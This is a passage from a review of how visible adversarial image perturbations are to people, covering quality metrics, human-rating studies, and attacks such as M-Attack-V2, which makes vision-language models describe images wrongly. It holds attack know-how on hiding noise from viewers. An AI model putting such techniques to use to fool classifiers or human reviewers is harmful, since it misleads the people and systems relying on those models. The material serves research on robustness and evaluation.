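The two researchers judged the results on 100 images themselves. Most of the images from the ordinary fast gradient sign attack already looked the same as the originals, but a few had what they called "rainbow snow" in smooth regions. The new attack improved some of these but made others worse, because in images with few busy areas it had to make large changes to the few pixels it could use.

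### Matching the spectrum of the image

IFAP (Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation), published by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, is a more recent attempt to fit noise to the image. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method first computes noise from the model's gradients. It then splits the noise into frequency components with the discrete cosine transform and adjusts their strengths to follow the image's spectrum. Earlier methods kept or removed the same frequency bands in every image.

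Laboratory results partly support this approach. Patterns mask similar patterns best, so noise with the same spectrum as a gravel texture should be hard to see in gravel.

But a spectrum of the whole image doesn't show where each frequency occurs. In a photograph that is half sky and half gravel, the high frequencies come almost entirely from the gravel. If IFAP matches only the overall spectrum, it could satisfy its constraint while putting gravel-like grain in the sky. Matching the spectrum separately in small blocks would avoid this, but the noise in the sky would then have to be low-frequency, which has its own drawbacks on a plain background.

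Doshisha University reports that IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing methods, and that the noise was more resistant to JPEG compression and blurring, but it gives no figures. Photographs usually have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise that follows their spectrum should survive compression better than fine grain. One metric the university describes, frequency cosine similarity, measures how closely the noise's spectrum resembles the image's. IFAP is designed to make the two spectra similar, so a good score is not independent evidence that the noise is hard to see.

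### Viewers and quality scores

| Method | Noise in a smooth region | How the designers judged visibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Smooth Adversarial Examples* | slow variation | MAD score, magnified images |
| SSAH | mostly pixel-scale patterns | FID, low-frequency change, colour distance, sample images |
| Ho and Wookey | little or none, if the image has busy areas | the two researchers' own inspection |
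| IFAP | depends on the image's spectrum | computed similarity scores |

None of these accounts describes a test with independent viewers. The MAD score has the best support, because a separate study compared fifteen measures with viewers' ratings of adversarial images and found that MAD matched the ratings most closely. But most common attacks produce grainy noise, so MAD may not work as well for noise that varies gradually across the image.

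Newer attacks still rely on such scores. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines noise from ten existing attacks and adjusts the mixture to fool the classifier while keeping SSIM high. The paper uses SSIM, LPIPS and FID to assess how visible the result is to people. None of the three takes viewing distance as an input, so each gives an image file the same score whether someone views it as a thumbnail or full screen.

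## How people judge adversarial images

Quality scores only estimate what viewers will notice, so several research groups have shown people whole adversarial images and asked whether an image looked altered, how real it looked or what it showed. Viewers often notice more than attack papers suggest. However, none of the groups asked where the noise was or isolated the effect of its location, so their studies don't directly test the claim about smooth areas.

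### Noise at budgets of 8 and 16

M-Attack-V2 makes vision-language models describe one picture as if it were another. It computes its noise on models that the attacker can run, and the same noise often fools commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could see the noise. Participants looked at 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The table gives averages over ten groups of participants.

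| | Budget of 16 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images labelled "perturbed" | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images labelled "perturbed" | 2% | 6.9% |
| All images labelled correctly | 70% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the last row. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58 per cent of the altered images passed as unaltered at the larger budget, even though participants knew to look for noise.

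Part of the reason is that participants were cautious. In a standard model of detection, viewers' suspicion varies from image to image along a bell curve, and they flag any image that arouses more suspicion than a set cut-off. Under this model, the curves for clean and altered images are 1.85 standard deviations apart at a budget of 16 and 0.88 apart at a budget of 8. With a cut-off halfway between the curves, the same viewers would have labelled about 82 per cent of images correctly at a budget of 16 and 67 per cent at a budget of 8.

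The model may be wrong, though, because the paper reports only averages, not which images people flagged. The noise might have been obvious in the 41 per cent of photographs with large smooth areas and invisible in the rest. With a few lucky guesses, viewers would again flag 42 per cent, and moving the cut-off would hardly help them. Results for individual images could distinguish between these explanations.

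Checking real uploads would be harder. If one image in a thousand were altered, a reviewer with the error rates for a budget of 16 would flag about 48 clean images for every altered one. Halving the budget to avoid notice may also make an attack less effective. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 94 to 69 per cent against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 100 to 98 per cent against Grok 4.7.

In a second study, ten participants each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16. Participants were told that exactly half of the images had been perturbed and were asked to pick the 20 most perturbed, but all 40 were adversarial. The middle column below converts the paper's L1 figures to grey levels, assuming that they are average changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

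| Attack | Average change (grey levels) | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 8 | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 10 | 32% |

The shares have to average 50 per cent because each participant picked half of the images. They therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people detect each one. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with a subtler attack, participants would have had to pick more images from the other three.

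The ranking shows that attacks with equal budgets can look very different. Some of the difference comes from how much of the budget each attack uses. M-Attack, for example, changes pixel values about half as much as SSA-CWA. But participants picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, even though its changes are slightly smaller. The form or placement of its noise must have made it more noticeable, but the study didn't vary either one separately.

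People's judgements also depend on what they are asked. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether single images were "natural and realistic". They accepted 77.3 per cent of images altered by projected gradient descent with a budget of 16, but only 19.0 per cent of images with adversarial patches. Someone who accepts an image as natural might still suspect it if told to look for noise. The published comparison covers only adversarial images, so it doesn't show how many clean photographs the same people would have rejected.

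### Attacks without an Lp limit

Some attacks make changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall, without limiting the Lp norm. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 online participants. Three change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

The researchers invited 599 people and kept those who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, but never saw an original and its altered version side by side. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

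| Attack | Method | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2. The difference was more than 1.0 for all six attacks, so none met this standard, despite claims that they were invisible.

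cAdv had done much better in an earlier test. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced the attack, reported a viewer preference score of 0.476 for cAdv images, where 0.5 is ideal. Larger changes to pixel values lowered the score only to 0.437, which was not a significant drop. For an ordinary noise attack, raising the limit on pixel changes to about a third of the full pixel range lowered the score from 0.497 to 0.332.

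Fazlija and colleagues suggest two reasons why the attacks looked worse in their tests. The attacks' designers may have chosen flattering examples for their papers. The classifier had also been trained to resist attacks, so fooling it may have required more obvious changes. The result may therefore apply less to attacks on ordinary classifiers.

SCOOTER also gives more reason to doubt computed scores. Viewers rated NCF's images the worst of the six, but those images had by far the best Fréchet distance, a measure closely related to the FID score used in the SSAH paper.

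The study did not record where viewers noticed changes or vary the local variance of the altered regions. Variance may also not explain whether people notice recolouring. Fazlija and colleagues note that a wall looks natural in many colours, but a person or the sky looks natural in only a few. Walls and skies can both be smooth, so the difference in this case comes from what the region shows.

### Equal norms that look different

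Two older studies tested whether Lp norms match human judgement. In one, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to name what corrupted images showed. *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (Quan, 2020) reports that they found mismatches between the norms and perception. However, this test is lenient, because a person can see strong noise all over a photograph of a dog and still recognise the dog.

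In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), participants indicated when a changing image first looked different from the original. No norm of the pixel changes matched their answers, nor did SSIM or distances between neural networks' internal representations. The 3-norm came closest, though its results varied considerably.

The 3-norm cubes each change, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root, so it gives large changes more weight than L2 does. Changing 100 pixels by 8 grey levels and changing one pixel by 80 levels both give an L2 norm of 80, but the 3-norm is about 37 for the first change and 80 for the second. That fits Watson and Solomon's model, in which the largest differences dominate. But like L2, the 3-norm ignores location, so it can't account for masking.

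For a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, Quan showed 165 people on Mechanical Turk one image at a time and asked whether someone had perturbed it to fool an AI program. The images came from successive stages of four attacks, each of which gradually reduced its noise.

A genetic algorithm that minimised L2 distance was clearly the best of the four attacks on that measure, but viewers found its noise about as noticeable as the boundary attack's. The boundary attack starts from a picture of the wrong object and moves it step by step towards the original. After 50,000 steps, viewers could hardly tell its images from clean ones. In one photograph of a squirrel, the genetic algorithm left a visible patch of the wrong colour on the neck, although its L2 distance was little more than a third of the boundary attack's.

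The baseline for clean images is imprecise because five people each judged only 20 images. With 100 judgements, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The squirrel example is still useful because it shows that a local flaw can be easier to notice than a larger total change. Quan did not ask viewers where they saw the noise.

### Detailed photographs and clean backgrounds

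*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) has the largest set of judgements, with 30,369 answers from computer science students across 1,526 questionnaires. It covers 20 attacks on six datasets. Some attacks add noise, while others add patches or alter the whole image, for example with a colour filter. Each student had one of three tasks: comparing an image with its original, judging it after seeing three clean images from the same dataset, or judging it with no reference.

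| Task | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Three clean reference images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

Students without a reference flagged more altered images than those with three clean examples, so Liu and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar viewers are not easier to fool. But the students without a reference also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. They were more suspicious and slightly worse at telling the images apart, as shown by the smaller separation in the last column, which uses the same detection model as before.

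In *Hide and Seek*, students judged images from attacks that add noise to a classifier's input, mostly with a budget of 8. They flagged an average of 62 per cent of the images when they had the original and 49 per cent when they had only clean examples. The second figure is well above the 27.4 per cent for M-Attack-V2 at the same budget, but both the attacks and the images differ, and five of the six datasets in *Hide and Seek* consist of very small pictures.

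The students' results fit the claim that noise is easier to notice in smooth areas. They had more trouble finding noise in the detailed photographs of ImageNet. In SYNDIGIT, a set of artificial digits that Liu and colleagues describe as having clean backgrounds, they flagged most attacks at high rates. The computed scores hardly changed between datasets, so they did not reflect this difference in what people noticed.

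This is weak evidence about smoothness, because Liu and colleagues also resized the images differently. They shrank the ImageNet photographs slightly, to 200 pixels across, but enlarged the small images fourfold, which by itself makes pixel noise easier to see. People also detected patches at high rates in SYNDIGIT. Texture does little to hide a bold black-and-white square, so something other than masking probably contributed to those rates.

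False alarms also complicate the comparison. In MNIST-M, which places digits over fragments of photographs, students without a reference wrongly flagged 48.8 per cent of the clean images. The rate for ImageNet stayed below 5.5 per cent in all three tasks. People evidently know what an ordinary photograph should look like, but a small, busy, artificial picture can seem suspicious even when it is unaltered. A fair comparison of smooth and textured images therefore needs a false-alarm rate for each.

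Liu and colleagues had first tried to recruit through Mechanical Turk. In 200 questionnaires, workers with approval ratings above 95 per cent gave almost random answers. They called about half of the pairs different, whether the images were identical or completely different. Random answers bring the rates for clean and altered images closer together, which can make visible noise seem undetectable. They could have contributed to Quan's finding that people could hardly tell late boundary-attack images from clean ones. They are less of a concern for the *Adversarial Camouflage* result, because random answers can't explain why viewers accepted four times as many noisy images as patched ones.

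### Moving noise out of smooth areas

Two studies came closer to testing the effect of the noise's location by altering the same photographs in two ways. Göpfert and colleagues ran an ordinary iterative attack on 80 photographs, then ran it again with the noise confined to areas of high local entropy. Local entropy measures how many grey levels occur around a pixel and how evenly the surrounding pixels are distributed among them. Both versions of each photograph had to make the classifier choose the attacker's label with 99 per cent confidence.

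Thirty-five participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". One third of the pairs were identical, one third contained the ordinary attack and one third contained the confined attack. Participants called pairs with the ordinary attack identical less than half the time and pairs with the confined attack identical more than half the time. The effect size was about 2.3, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

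In the paper's own test, participants called pairs with confined noise identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical, so its conclusion that people did not perceive the noise is too strong. Confining the noise made it much harder to see, but some of it remained visible.

The result also doesn't show that texture alone made the difference, because the two attacks could use different amounts of noise. In a separate illustration, Göpfert and colleagues confined noise to random blotches, regardless of texture. The attack took 14 steps when the average strength across the image was 0.43 of the maximum, 17 steps at 0.14 and 86 steps at 0.04. Multiplying strength by steps gives the most that an average pixel could change, equivalent to 6.0, 2.4 and 3.4 full-strength steps respectively. Confining the noise could therefore reduce the total even when its location was random.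 The entropy version may have looked better partly because it contained less noise.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of texture. Like standard deviation, it is the same for the edge and shuffled patches. According to the paper's appendix, some noise remained visible around pronounced edges. Entropy can also be high in a smooth area. If the paper's cut-off of 4.2 is in bits, a sky that shades evenly through 19 grey levels would pass it, with an entropy of about 4.25.

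Quan's second study accounted better for the amount of noise. When his attack measures distortion, it multiplies pixel changes by 1 in smooth areas, 0.3 on edges and 0.5 in textures. The comparison attack minimised unweighted L2 distance. After 20,000 queries to the classifier, the weighted attack generally had a similar or larger L2 distance, so any advantage it had is unlikely to come from adding less noise.

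Twenty-one volunteers saw each of 20 original images beside both altered versions and chose the version closer to the original.

| Answer | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted noise is closer | 219 | 52.1% |
| Plain L2 noise is closer | 71 | 16.9% |
| Cannot decide | 130 | 31.0% |

About three-quarters of the responses that stated a preference favoured moving noise out of smooth areas. Quan suggested that some responses were undecided because the photographs had too few edges or textures to hold the noise, and others because the images were too small to show the details.

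This is good evidence for placing less noise in smooth areas, but it doesn't show whether texture or edges hide the noise better. The weights allow more noise on edges than in texture, the opposite of what research on just noticeable differences recommends. A third version with those two weights swapped would have tested that choice.

The noise was also unusual because these attacks begin with a photograph of the wrong object and leave faint traces of it in the result. Quan's examples show this "ghosting" on the back of a sea lion and a watermark-like pattern across a plain background. People may notice a recognisable shape on a plain surface more than grain of the same strength, so the advantage could be smaller for ordinary pixel noise.

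### What artists' experience could add

Artists use two programs, Glaze and Nightshade, to perturb their work and hinder its use in training image generators. They know the picture well and can compare it with the original, so they may notice a faint change that a visitor to an online gallery would miss. The noise is also harder to hide in drawings with flat colours and little texture.

User reports can show which pictures cause trouble and how much change artists will accept. They can't give a detection rate, because users know the program has altered the picture and choose to take part. Artists who disliked the results may have stopped using the program, while those most worried about imitation may tolerate more noise. Complaints about skies and flat colours might also reflect how often artists paint them. To correct for that, a survey would also need to count the pictures users found acceptable.

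### A direct test of location

The two studies that compared different placements of noise in the same photographs also changed something else or used an unusual kind of noise. Neither included a version with noise only in smooth areas, so neither directly tested whether people notice noise more there.

1. Choose photographs that contain a smooth region, a textured region and a strong edge. Give the regions equal areas and similar brightness, and place them equally far from the centre. Include smooth objects and textured backgrounds, such as a white van in front of a hedge, so that smoothness does not simply stand in for background.
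2. Make one version of each photograph for each region, with the same noise at the same contrast. Copied noise may no longer fool the classifier, but that doesn't matter when the question is what people see.
3. Repeat this at several strengths. A single strength could be obvious everywhere or invisible everywhere, and either would conceal a real difference.
4. Show each viewer only one version of a photograph, mixed with clean photographs of the same kind.
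5. Ask whether the image has been altered, and then ask the viewer to click on the place that gave it away.

The clicks would separate people who saw the noise from those who guessed correctly or objected to something else. Only one of two groups of viewers should see the original for comparison, because thresholds in photographs appear to rise more steeply with contrast when there is no original. A third group could do an unrelated task and answer questions about the noise only afterwards, to test whether people notice it without looking for it.

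If people detected a given noise 50 per cent of the time in smooth areas and 35 per cent of the time in texture, a test with about 170 independent judgements for each type of area would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. Repeated answers from one person, or about one photograph, are not independent, so the test would need more judgements than that, but the number should be manageable given that SCOOTER collected more than 34,000 ratings.

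An attacker would also want to compare how noticeable the noise is in each region when it is just strong enough to fool the classifier. If the classifier relies mainly on a smooth object, noise confined to the texture around it might have to be so strong that people notice it more easily than weaker noise on the object.
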